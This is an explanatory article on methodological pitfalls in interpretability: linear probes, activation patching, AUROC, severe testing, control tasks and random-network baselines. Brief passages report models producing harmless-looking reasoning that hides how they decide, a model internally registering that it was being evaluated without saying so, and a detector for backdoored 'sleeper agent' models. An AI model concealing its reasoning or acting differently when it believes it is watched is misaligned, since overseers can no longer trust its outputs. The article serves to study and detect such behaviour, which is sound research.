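# Confirmation bias in interpretability: when probes and activation patching test an expected concept

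## How researchers look for a named concept inside a language model

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Much of it starts from a concept that people already have a word for. Researchers might ask whether a language model represents the truth of a statement, or the fact that a prompt is only a test, and then search for that concept in the numbers the model computes. They mainly use two techniques. A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict a label, such as "true" or "false", from those numbers. Activation patching copies some of the numbers from one run of the model into another to see whether the output changes.

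Safety researchers look for concepts inside a model because its text may not reveal what they want to know. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its answer, and that models may learn to produce harmless-looking text. This concern has grown as models have advanced. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A detector that works on the model's internal numbers would help, but someone has to decide in advance what it should detect, such as deception or a request for help with a cyberattack.

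### Activations and the residual stream

A language model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, that is, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In the transformer, the design behind today's AI assistants, each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between token positions, and the other part, a multi-layer perceptron or MLP, transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither part replaces the vector it receives. Each computes an output and adds it on. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the step for layer $\ell$ as

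$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the vector after the attention part has made its addition. (The formula leaves out some rescaling.) Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and whatever one layer adds stays there for later layers to use unless one of them removes it. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score for every possible next token.

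An activation is the list of numbers at one layer and one token position. A residual-stream activation may have a few hundred entries in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. A 40-layer model with a 100-token prompt produces 4,000 activations in the residual stream alone, so researchers have to choose which layers and token positions to use. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, studied statements such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan." and, for LLaMA-2-13B, took the activation at layer 15 at the closing full stop. Natarajan and colleagues used layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and averaged the activations over the whole response except its last five tokens.

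### A concept as a direction

The entries in the list mostly do not stand for one concept each. Single neurons often respond to several things that seem unrelated to a human reader. There is a further reason not to expect a match in the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues note that one could rotate the whole space, along with the matrices that act on it, without changing the model's behavior, so nothing distinguishes the individual axes from other directions.

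So researchers look for directions instead. On the linear representation hypothesis, a concept corresponds to a direction $v$ in activation space, and the projection

$$v \cdot h = v_1h_1 + v_2h_2 + \dots + v_dh_d$$

measures roughly how strongly the concept is present in the activation $h$. Adding a multiple of $v$ to the activation should also push the model's behaviour towards the concept, and subtracting it should push the behaviour away. A strong version of the hypothesis covers every concept a model uses. A weaker one covers only some of them, and Barez and colleagues find good support for the weaker version and a number of counterexamples to the strong one.

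### Two ways to compute the direction

Both methods need labelled examples, which researchers often get by writing contrast prompts that differ in the expected concept. To study deception, Natarajan and colleagues used the same text as the model's response ("The blue whale is the...") after two different instructions, one to pretend to be an honest person and the other to pretend to be a deceptive one. They labelled each response by the instruction that preceded it, and dropped its last five tokens so that the probe could not simply detect whether the finished sentence was true.

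Logistic regression then looks for weights $w$ and an offset $b$ that turn each activation into a probability:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ to minimize the cross-entropy loss, $-\sum [\,y\log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,]$, where $y$ is 1 for examples with the concept and 0 for the rest. Researchers use the weight vector $w$ as the concept direction.

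The other method involves no training at all. Average the activations of the positive examples, average those of the negative ones, and subtract:

$$v = \mu^+ - \mu^-.$$

A made-up example with two numbers per activation shows how the methods can give different results. Suppose a casually worded false statement has the activation (0, 0), making a statement true adds (2, 0), and wording it formally adds (3, 2). Four statements cover every combination of truth and wording.

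| Statement | Activation | Score along (2, 0) | Score along (2, −3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, casual | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| False, formal | (3, 2) | 6 | 0 |
| True, casual | (2, 0) | 4 | 4 |
| True, formal | (5, 2) | 10 | 4 |

The true statements average (3.5, 1) and the false ones (1.5, 1), so the difference of means is (2, 0), which is exactly what truth added. But when used as a classifier, it gives the formal false statement a higher score than the casual true one, because formal wording also has a component along (2, 0).

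Logistic regression converges on the direction (2, −3). This is at right angles to (3, 2), so formal wording has no effect on the score, and every true statement scores 4 while every false one scores 0. With an offset of −2, the probe assigns them probabilities of about 0.88 and 0.12. Further training would increase the size of the weights and move these probabilities towards 1 and 0. Many researchers add a penalty on large weights (L2 regularisation), which in this example would put the result somewhere between the two directions.

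The direction (2, −3) is clearly better for sorting these four statements, while (2, 0) is better for finding out what the model adds when a statement is true. Marks and Tegmark describe this geometry as a weakness of logistic regression. In their experiments, the difference of means classified about as accurately and gave directions with more influence on the model's output. They also offer a corrected probe for data from the same source as the training set. It multiplies the difference of means by the inverse of the covariance matrix within the classes, which allows for interfering features such as formality. Researchers still use both basic methods, and *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) applies the two to the same residual-stream activations.

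### Scoring a detector

The usual measure of how well a score separates two groups is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one.

The table has two true and two false statements, which make four true-false pairs. Along (2, 0), the formal true statement (10) scores higher than both false ones (0 and 6), but the casual true statement (4) scores higher than only one of them. Three of the four pairs are therefore ranked correctly, for an AUROC of 0.75. Along (2, −3), all four pairs are ranked correctly and the AUROC is 1. Random scores would give 0.5 on average, and a detector that ranked every pair backwards would get 0. In practice, researchers compute the AUROC on examples they did not use to find the direction.

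AUROC doesn't determine where to set the threshold, but a working monitor needs one. A detector that flags everything above 5 along (2, 0) catches one true statement and wrongly flags one false one. Raising the threshold to 7 removes the false alarm. The choice can matter a great deal when false alarms are a serious problem. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by AI agents, a probe for falsification reached an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the positive cases with a threshold that wrongly flagged 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% with a threshold that wrongly flagged 1%.

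A detector can reach a high AUROC with very little data. Barez and colleagues describe one that MacDiarmid and colleagues built in 2024 for "sleeper agents", models trained to behave well until a trigger appears in the prompt. The detector used a direction computed as the difference between mean activations for contrasting pairs, such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" answered yes and the same question answered no. None of these examples contained the trigger or the harmful behaviour, but the detector still identified the triggered cases with an AUROC above 0.99.

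### Activation patching

A probe leaves the model alone and only looks at what it computes. Activation patching changes the computation. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with two short prompts, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The aim is to find out which activations carry the information about the landmark. The procedure takes three runs:

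1. In the clean run, the model gets "The Colosseum is in" and favours "Rome" as the next token. The researcher saves all the activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the model gets "The Louvre is in" and favours "Paris".
3. In the patched run, the model gets the Louvre prompt again, but at one chosen place, say layer 10 over the name of the landmark, the researcher overwrites the activation with the saved one from the Colosseum run. The later layers carry on from there as usual.

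A convenient measure of the change in the output is the score for "Rome" minus the score for "Paris". Suppose, for illustration, that this difference is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run. The single replacement has then moved the output three quarters of the way towards the clean answer. Researchers repeat the patched run for each layer and token position of interest to map where a replacement matters. The map reflects only the difference between the two prompts. Both are English sentences about a landmark's location, so patching between them will not find the parts of the model that handle English.

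Researchers can also copy activations from the corrupted run into the clean one, which Heimersheim and Nanda stress is a different test. Copying clean activations into the corrupted run shows which of them are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying corrupted activations into the clean run shows which clean activations are necessary for it. Suppose a component responds only when signals A and B are both correct. Restoring A alone in the corrupted run doesn't restore the behaviour, because B is still wrong, but corrupting A alone in the clean run breaks it. If either signal were enough, restoring A would restore the behaviour and corrupting A would not break it.

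Marks and Tegmark used patching to choose which activations to train their probes on. They gave LLaMA-2-13B a few statements labelled TRUE or FALSE, followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They saved the activations from the same prompt with Toronto in place of Chicago, copied them one at a time into the Chicago run, and recorded how far the output moved from FALSE towards TRUE. Three groups of activations had a clear effect. The first was over the city's name, the second over the end of the statement and its full stop, and the third at the end of the prompt, just before the model's answer. Marks and Tegmark hypothesised that the second group stored the truth of the whole statement, and they took the layer-15 activation for their probing experiments from that group.

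All of these experiments use whole-state patching, which replaces the complete activation at a site. Subspace patching replaces only the part of the activation that lies along chosen directions, such as one found with a probe.

### Starting with a name, or without one

Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish two approaches to interpretability. In hypothesis-driven work, researchers propose a concept and look for the parts of the network that correspond to it. In unsupervised discovery, which needs no labels, they break the network into parts first and then try to work out what each part does.

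Its best-known tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild activations from a few ingredients at a time. It turns an activation $x$ into a list $z$, often longer than $x$, and then turns $z$ back into an approximation $\hat{x}$. In one standard version, training minimises

$$\lVert \hat{x} - x \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1.$$

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. The second pushes most entries of $z$ to zero, more strongly when $\lambda$ is larger. Researchers interpret the entries, or features, only after training. A person or another language model looks at the texts on which a feature is large and gives it a name. Early work on a one-layer model found features for Arabic text and for citations in scientific papers.

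A newer method produces descriptions of activations directly. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from that description. When they used the method on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, some of the descriptions indicated that the model thought it was being evaluated, even though it had not written this.

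Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, distinguish hypothesis-driven work, where the concept is an input, from unsupervised discovery, where it is an output. They think sparse autoencoders are most useful for discovery. For hypothesis-driven work, they cite a comparison by Kantamneni and colleagues on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. In that comparison, classifiers using sparse-autoencoder features did no better than classifiers using the original activations.

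Monitoring is a task of the first kind, and a probe adds little computation to it because the model computes its activations anyway. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. Their best probes performed about as well as asking Gemini 2.5 Flash or Pro to judge each request, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Passing the 8% of cases where the probe was uncertain to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than using either the probe or Flash alone. Google now runs misuse probes based on this work in the public versions of Gemini.

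## When a positive result says little about the concept

Google can judge a misuse probe by how many harmful requests it catches and how many harmless ones it flags. A researcher who reports that a model represents deception is also claiming something about what the activations stand for. A high AUROC supports that claim only if the probe would have scored lower had the model not represented deception. If every deceptive example in the data involves role-play and no honest example does, a probe that detects role-play gets the same score as one that detects deception.

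Calling such mistakes "confirmation bias" is ambiguous because the phrase has several meanings. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, noted that some psychologists used it for explaining away contrary information, and others for choosing tests that carry little risk of a contrary result. In interpretability, it helps to distinguish a researcher's habit of looking for evidence that agrees with the hypothesis from a flaw in the test, namely that it would come out positive whether or not the hypothesis is true. Either can occur without the other, since a sceptic can run a flawed test by accident and someone who badly wants a positive result can still run a good one.

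### The 2-4-6 experiment

In the classic study of confirmation bias, *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) asked 29 psychology undergraduates to discover a simple rule, which was "three numbers in increasing order". He told them that 2, 4, 6 fitted the rule. The students then wrote down other sets of three numbers, and after each one Wason told them whether it fitted. They were to announce the rule only when they felt highly confident.

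Six students announced the correct rule on their first attempt. 22 first announced a wrong rule, most often that the numbers go up in twos, and one never announced a rule at all. The 22 had tried an average of 3.7 sets before their first announcement, compared with 8.0 for the six who were right. Fifteen of the 22 had never written down a set that went against a reason they had already given. Even after Wason told students that their rule was wrong, in more than half the cases the next set they tried still fitted it.

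Suppose a student thinks the rule is "increasing by 2" when it is actually "increasing". If the student tries 6, 8, 10, the answer is "yes", as it would be for any other set that increases by 2. Trying 6, 4, 2 gets a "no", which doesn't help either, because both rules exclude it. The student needs a set on which the two rules disagree, such as 2, 4, 7.

The same goes for the deception probe. Its test data include negative examples, but honest examples without role-play are like 6, 4, 2, because a probe for deception and a probe for role-play would both give them low scores. To tell the two apart, the researcher needs examples of honest role-play and of deception without role-play.

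Klayman and Ha call the students' habit the positive test strategy, which means examining cases where you expect to find the property. They argue that it is often sensible. Wason had chosen a rule broader than the obvious guesses, so positive tests of those guesses could never fail. If the rule had been "three even numbers", the positive test 1, 3, 5 would have refuted the guess "increasing by 2".

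Positive tests are also efficient when the property is rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people in 1,000 have a disease, and that a hypothesis about its risk factors picks out 100 people, 60 of them correctly. Examining the people it picks out reveals an error 40% of the time. Examining the other 900 reveals one of the 40 missed cases only about 4% of the time. Klayman and Ha derive the general relation for a hypothesis that picks out about as many cases as really exist:

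$$z^+ \approx z^-\,\frac{1-p}{p},$$

where $p$ is the share of cases with the property, $z^+$ is the chance that a positive prediction is wrong and $z^-$ the chance that a negative one is. With $p = 0.1$, a positive test is nine times as likely to expose a mistake.

Klayman and Ha therefore advise picking the cases most likely to prove the hypothesis wrong, whether those are positive or negative tests. Naming the alternative also seems to help. They describe a version of Wason's task that Tweney and colleagues ran in 1980, in which the experimenter called each set either "DAX" or "MED" instead of saying whether it fitted the rule. People made even fewer negative tests than usual, but they solved the task much more often because they treated MED as a second rule and tested that too. An interpretability researcher could do something similar by naming the most likely confound and training a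 probe for it.

### Severe tests

In *Severe Testing*, the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo (2025) argues that data support a hypothesis only if they agree with it and if, with high probability, it would not have passed the test so well had it been false. A hypothesis that meets both conditions has passed a severe test. The second condition covers the whole procedure, including how the researcher arrived at the hypothesis and selected the data. Mayo adds that a researcher who sincerely tries to find flaws in a hypothesis can still fail to test it severely.

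*An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024) asks how likely a method would be to reveal the error if the supposed mechanism were absent. One way to find out is to try the method on a system whose design the researcher already knows.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020) raised this worry in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, criticising two popular approaches, heatmaps of important inputs and studies of single neurons, for relying on intuition instead of falsifiable hypotheses. Methods have changed considerably since then. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) finds that mechanistic work now states falsifiable hypotheses more often, though many current interpretations still fall short. Sharkey and colleagues likewise regret that researchers have commonly treated a first description of a component as a conclusion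 rather than a hypothesis to test.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Bayes' rule shows how much the second condition matters. Suppose a researcher starts with a probability of 0.3 that a model represents deception and 0.7 that it represents only a confound, such as role-play. The probe passes if its AUROC is above a threshold fixed in advance. It passes with probability 0.95 if the concept is there, and with probability $q$ if only the confound is. After a pass, the probability of the concept is

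$$P(\text{concept} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{0.3 \times 0.95}{0.3 \times 0.95 + 0.7 \times q}.$$

If the data hardly separate the two, $q$ might be 0.9. The result is then 0.285/0.915, or about 0.31, so the researcher has learned almost nothing. Including enough honest role-play in the data to bring $q$ down to 0.05 raises the result to 0.285/0.320, or about 0.89.

| Chance that the confound alone passes | Probability of the concept after a pass | After a failure |
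|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.02 |

The probe is equally good at detecting the concept in both rows. If it always passed when the concept was there, the probability of 0.31 would rise only to 0.32. Ten independent passes on the weak test would raise it only to about 0.42, and passes on ten datasets with the same confound would not be independent.

Mayo would object that the example has only one rival hypothesis. A single white swan refutes "all swans are black", but it is poor evidence that exactly 90% of swans are white, since it fits many other percentages. The 0.89 is weak for the same reason, because other confounds could also fit the result. Suppose that 0.2 of the initial 0.7 belongs to a second confound that nobody thought of, such as a difference in sentence length, and that this confound would pass the test 90% of the time. The probability of the concept after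 a pass is then 0.285/(0.285 + 0.025 + 0.18), or about 0.58. A test against one named confound is therefore convincing only to the extent that there is good reason to think no other confound would pass.

### Choosing the layer, the token, the prompt and the metric

The example also assumes a single test, fixed in advance. With many tests, some can come out positive by chance. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A typical scan covers about 130,000 small volumes, or voxels, and the usual analysis tests each one separately. If each inactive voxel had a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing the threshold, about 130 would pass. The salmon analysis showed active clusters in the brain cavity and spinal column,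 which disappeared when the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

A researcher training a probe can likewise choose among thousands of activations, and among different prompts, types of probe and measures of success. Suppose someone tries 20 combinations and reports the best. If a confound passes each one 5% of the time, independently, the chance that it passes at least once is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 0.64. In the example above, the probability of the concept then drops from 0.89 to about 0.40. The drop would usually be smaller in practice, because activations at neighbouring layers resemble each other and so real trials aren't independent.

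Researchers can get false positives without cheating. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, simulated experiments with no real effect and allowed the analyst four ordinary choices: picking between two outcome measures, adding subjects after a first look at the results, controlling for gender, and dropping one of three conditions. With all four, 60.7% of the experiments produced at least one result significant at the 5% level. They also ran a real experiment in which students seemed to become nearly a year and a half younger by listening to "When I'm Sixty-Four". They blame the combination of unclear standards for analysis and a desire for a positive result. When researchers habitually choose analyses this way, the test itself becomes less severe.

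In probing, researchers have this freedom when they choose a layer. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) describes the choice as often ad hoc and reports that many studies try a range of layers and present the best result. The best layer may simply be the one where the contrast prompts differ most in their surface wording. The choice of prompts can also matter, because it affects which concepts fit the labels. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out that activation patching results can vary with the metric and with how researchers corrupt the prompt. They count such choices as part of the evidence.

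Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how far the choices can change a conclusion. The study looked for circuits, sets of connections that supposedly carry out a task inside a model, in GPT-2 small. The task was to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name. Mahale registered the plan beforehand and varied seven choices, including the metric and the method of corruption, using only options from published implementations. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. Mahale converted each circuit into a short statement of where in the model the behaviour arises and how widely it is spread.

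Two such statements disagreed 73.2% of the time. The most common one placed the behaviour in early layers, and the second most common placed it in late layers. The choice of metric had the largest effect, but 59.4% of pairs still disagreed when the metric was held fixed. Much of the remaining disagreement came from differences in circuit size. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and looked only at which layers they pointed to, the disagreement fell to 27.1%, compared with 38.2% for random circuits of the same size. So the circuits contain information, but an analyst could have reached the opposite conclusion with equally defensible settings. These results come from one small model and one task, and other cases may be better or worse.

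Some results hardly depend on the choice of layer. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compared layers for three concepts, including truthfulness and sentiment, in each of three models. It selected the best direction on one set of held-out data and scored it on another. The AUROC at the layer used in the main experiments was always within 0.006 of that at the best layer. This is good evidence that the results did not come from a lucky choice of layer. It does not rule out a confound, because a confound present throughout the data could give equally stable scores.

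### What more data can fix

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from the scanner experiment but argues that interpretability has a deeper problem than a missing statistical correction. It distinguishes four ways an explanation can fail. The table adds an invented example of each, for a probe meant to detect truth.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
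| Estimation error | The result varies with the sample, the random seed or the settings, or the analysis lacks a correction for multiple comparisons | Two samples of 40 statements give quite different directions |
| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly | The model encodes truth in a way that no single direction can capture |
| Non-identifiability | Several incompatible explanations fit equally well | All the true statements are also familiar ones, so "truth" and "familiarity" fit equally well |
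| Mismatch between measure and claim | The researcher measures something other than what the claim is about | A probe can read truth from the activations, and the researcher concludes that the model uses it |

More data of the same kind reduce estimation error. With 4,000 statements instead of 40, the two directions would probably be much closer. Someone who tries many layers still has to correct for the number tried. A larger sample does not fix the other three failures. Fixing misspecification requires a different class of explanations, such as one that allows several directions or a curve.

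*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats non-identifiability as the most fundamental of the four, and illustrates it with a tiny network. The input $X$ is 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, each copy it, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. A researcher who switches B off sees that the output still follows the input, and may conclude that the network computes its output through A. Switching A off gives equally good evidence for B. Testing more inputs will never determine which explanation is right, and neither will preferring the simpler one, because the two are equally simple.

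Changing one unit at a time does settle it. If the researcher sets A to 1 while the input is 0, the output becomes 1, which the explanation with B alone fails to predict. Setting B to 1 refutes the explanation with A alone in the same way, leaving only the explanation with both units. The equivalent for the truth probe is to add unfamiliar true statements and familiar false ones. It is obvious which units to set in the tiny network, but finding the interventions that separate the explanations in a large model is still an open problem.

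Researchers also need a new measurement when the existing one doesn't match their claim. Comparing the model with a randomly initialised copy can show whether training contributed to a probe's success. To find out whether the model uses the information the probe finds, Hu and colleagues recommend selectively removing or changing that information and checking whether later computations change as expected.

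## What a probe's accuracy does and does not show

Suppose a probe reads a model's activations for film reviews and predicts with 90% accuracy whether each review is positive. By itself, this accuracy supports only the weakest conclusion, that the label is decodable, meaning that a classifier can predict it from the activations. A stronger conclusion is that the model computed the label by combining the words into a judgement of the film, so the probe did not have to learn for itself that "dreadful" is a negative word. The strongest is that the model uses this judgement, so that its output would change if the judgement did.

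### How much the probe learns by itself

A flexible probe with enough training data can learn a task from almost any activations that still identify the words. Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this effect in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, using ELMo, a language model with an older design than the transformer. Their main task was part-of-speech tagging, in which the probe labels each word with one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb.

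They compared it with a control task. For every word in the vocabulary they drew a tag at random, and each occurrence of the word kept that tag whatever the sentence. "Cat" might always have tag 17 and "ran" tag 3. No rule of grammar connects these tags, so a probe can only succeed by recognising each word and memorising its tag. The selectivity of a probe is then

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

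| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The linear probe and the large MLP are almost equally accurate on the real tags. But the large MLP learns random tags nearly as well as real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 units lowers accuracy by only 0.1 points and raises selectivity to 16.6. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, was the most popular way to constrain a probe, but it left the large MLP's selectivity at about 4.

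Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify each word, which is a strong clue to its part of speech. If so, the first layer's small lead in accuracy is weak evidence of how well it represents grammar.

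### Objections to random labels

The control task assumes that activations cannot contain information about random labels, so a probe that predicts them must have learned them itself. *Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) tested this assumption on GPT-2. If it were right, a probe should learn random labels equally well from any activations. Resetting GPT-2's weights to random values lowered an MLP probe's accuracy on the random labels from 69.6% to 45.7%, and a logistic regression probe's from 48.8% to 35.8%. The trained activations evidently helped the probes learn the labels, perhaps by making the words easier to tell apart.

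They also tried a method without a separate probe. It tunes a prefix, a set of vectors placed before the text, so that GPT-2 itself outputs the tag. This method had the lowest selectivity of the three, at 19.8 against 24.4 for the MLP and 40.8 for logistic regression. But it did best on a different control, which used the randomised GPT-2. There it reached only 13.1% on the real tags, close to the 12.6% from always guessing the most common one, while the MLP reached 47.9%. Selectivity therefore depends on the probe and the activations together, and a low value doesn't prove that the accuracy came from the probe alone.

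Control tasks are still useful when researchers design them around a specific shortcut. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, studied the reasoning that models write before answering. They took the activation at each token of the reasoning and patched it into a run where the model had to answer immediately. They labelled the activation "recovering" if the model then answered correctly and "failed" if it didn't. For LLaMA 3.1 8B, about 17% of activations were recovering. They then trained linear probes to predict the label from the activation alone, on 25 tasks.

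Activations from early in the reasoning recover the answer more often, so a probe could take the obvious shortcut of detecting a token's position and predicting the success rate there. Mehrafarin and Konstas therefore built two controls. One gives every activation at a position the same random label. The other shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, which preserves only each position's success rate.

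| Average AUROC over 25 tasks | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Real labels | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| One random label per position | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Real labels shuffled within each position | 0.552 | 0.532 |

The real probes beat the shuffled control on all 25 tasks for both models, though on one task about judging causes, the AUROC for Qwen was only 0.524 and the margin 0.042. This is good evidence that the probes detect more than position, but it doesn't rule out other shortcuts. For example, an activation might recover the answer because its token is the answer, and a probe that recognised such tokens would also beat both controls.

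### Activations hold no more information than the text

There is a more basic problem with saying that a probe finds information "in" a model. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, define the amount of information that an activation $R$ carries about a label $T$ as the mutual information

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R),$$

where $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the label beforehand and $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the activation is known. A model computes its activations from the sentence $S$, and processing data cannot add information about the label, so $I(T;R) \le I(T;S)$. If different sentences always produce different activations, which is almost certain with lists of real numbers, one could in principle work backwards from the activations to the sentence. The two quantities are then equal.

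A perfect probe would do exactly as well on the raw text as on the activations, so its accuracy would be evidence about language but not about the model. The model can only change how easy the information is to extract, much as encrypting a letter makes it harder to read without removing any information. Pimentel and colleagues think that probing research should concentrate on defining and measuring this ease of extraction.

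"Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure" (Pimentel et al., 2020) disagrees with Hewitt and Liang about which probe to choose. It argues that researchers estimating how much information a representation contains should use the most accurate probe available, however complex, because a weak probe gives an underestimate. It also objects to penalising probes for memorisation, because knowing words is part of knowing a language. But a simple probe answers a different question, which is whether the information is in a form that later layers could easily use. Most claims that a model "represents" a concept seem closer to this second question, so there is still a good case for linear probes.

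Pimentel and colleagues also compared a multilingual version of BERT, an early transformer, with fastText, which gives each word a fixed vector regardless of context. BERT's activations were more informative about parts of speech in only five of 11 languages, and the advantage was at most 9% of the initial uncertainty. They were more informative about grammatical relations between words in all 11, by at most 12%. For parts of speech, fastText was estimated to be more informative in some languages, by 4.2% in Turkish. Perfect probes could not produce that result, which reflects how hard it is to train a probe on limited data.

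### Probing a network that has learned nothing

If a concept can be decoded mostly because of information in the text, a probe should also work on a network with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* demonstrates this with a randomly initialised BERT, which had learned nothing about sentiment or English. A simple probe on its activations for 300 sentences from film reviews predicted their sentiment better than chance. This is possible because a random network still tends to give different words different activations, and the probe can learn from its training labels which activations go with positive reviews.

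The remedy is to compare the trained model with many random ones. Train the same probe on $B$ randomised copies of the network, count how many score at least as well as the real one, and compute

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks that score at least as well}}{B + 1}.$$

With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. On 1,000 review sentences, sentiment probes on every layer of the trained BERT easily beat guessing, but none was significantly better than probes on the random networks. For parts of speech, only the middle layers passed this test. Beating chance was therefore poor evidence that BERT represents sentiment. The result doesn't show that BERT fails to represent it, and the later layers did show a rising trend.

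Researchers can also choose which weights to randomise. The same work probed Pythia-160m, a small language model, for the latitude and longitude of places around the world. This time it kept the trained word vectors at the input and randomised only the layers above them. Probes on the word vectors alone reached an $R^2$ (the share of the variation in the coordinates that a probe predicts) of about 0.45, which fell to about 0.38 after the random layers. The trained layers scored slightly higher than the word vectors, and the last ones scored clearly higher than their random counterparts. So the trained layers added something, but a large part of the score was already available from the word vectors.

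### Floor, ceiling and headroom

A random network shows what a probe can achieve without training of the model. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes a baseline without any model, and also asks how high a score could possibly go. Let $T$ be the quantity that the probe predicts, $I$ the full input, and $O$ some simple part or summary of the input that the researcher chooses in advance. The best prediction of $T$ from $O$ is the average value of $T$ given $O$, and its mean squared error is $\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(T \mid O)]$. Without any input, the error is $\mathrm{Var}(T)$. The highest $R^2$ that anyone can reach from $O$, or from $I$, is therefore

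$$\text{floor} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(T \mid O)]}{\mathrm{Var}(T)}, \qquad \text{ceiling} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(T \mid I)]}{\mathrm{Var}(T)}.$$

The ceiling can't be below the floor, because $I$ includes everything in $O$. It also limits every probe, because the model computes its activations from $I$. Garg calls the gap between the two the headroom, and measures how much of it a probe recovers:

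$$U = \frac{\text{probe} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}.$$

A probe that only matches the simple inputs has $U = 0$, and one that reaches the ceiling has $U = 1$. A probe that does worse than the simple inputs has a negative $U$.

In Garg's results for scGPT, a model of gene activity in single cells, a probe scored 0.81 on one dataset and only 0.57 on another. But the floors were 0.60 and 0.13, with a ceiling of 0.97 for both, so the probe recovered similar shares of the headroom, 57% and 52%. In another experiment, Garg probed a transformer that had learned to combine the results of several studies. On noisier data, the probe's score dropped from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also dropped, from 0.82 to 0.47, and $U$ rose slightly, from 0.78 to 0.82, so the lower score did not indicate a failure of the model.

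Pimentel and colleagues' argument makes it difficult to set a floor for language models, because the input text contains all the information that the activations do. Garg therefore uses a practical floor, the best score that standard classifiers reach from simple features of the text when trained only on the probe's own training data. The headroom then covers what the model adds through its knowledge or computation. The values of $U$ are approximate. Garg sets the ceiling to 1, which is exact for Othello but probably too high elsewhere, and this would make $U$ too low. $U$ would be too high if better text classifiers could raise the floor.

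| What the probe predicts | Simple inputs | Floor | Probe | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Othello square: black, white or empty (linear probe) | Who placed a disc where and when | 0.80 | 0.74 | −0.30 |
| The same (nonlinear probe) | The same | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
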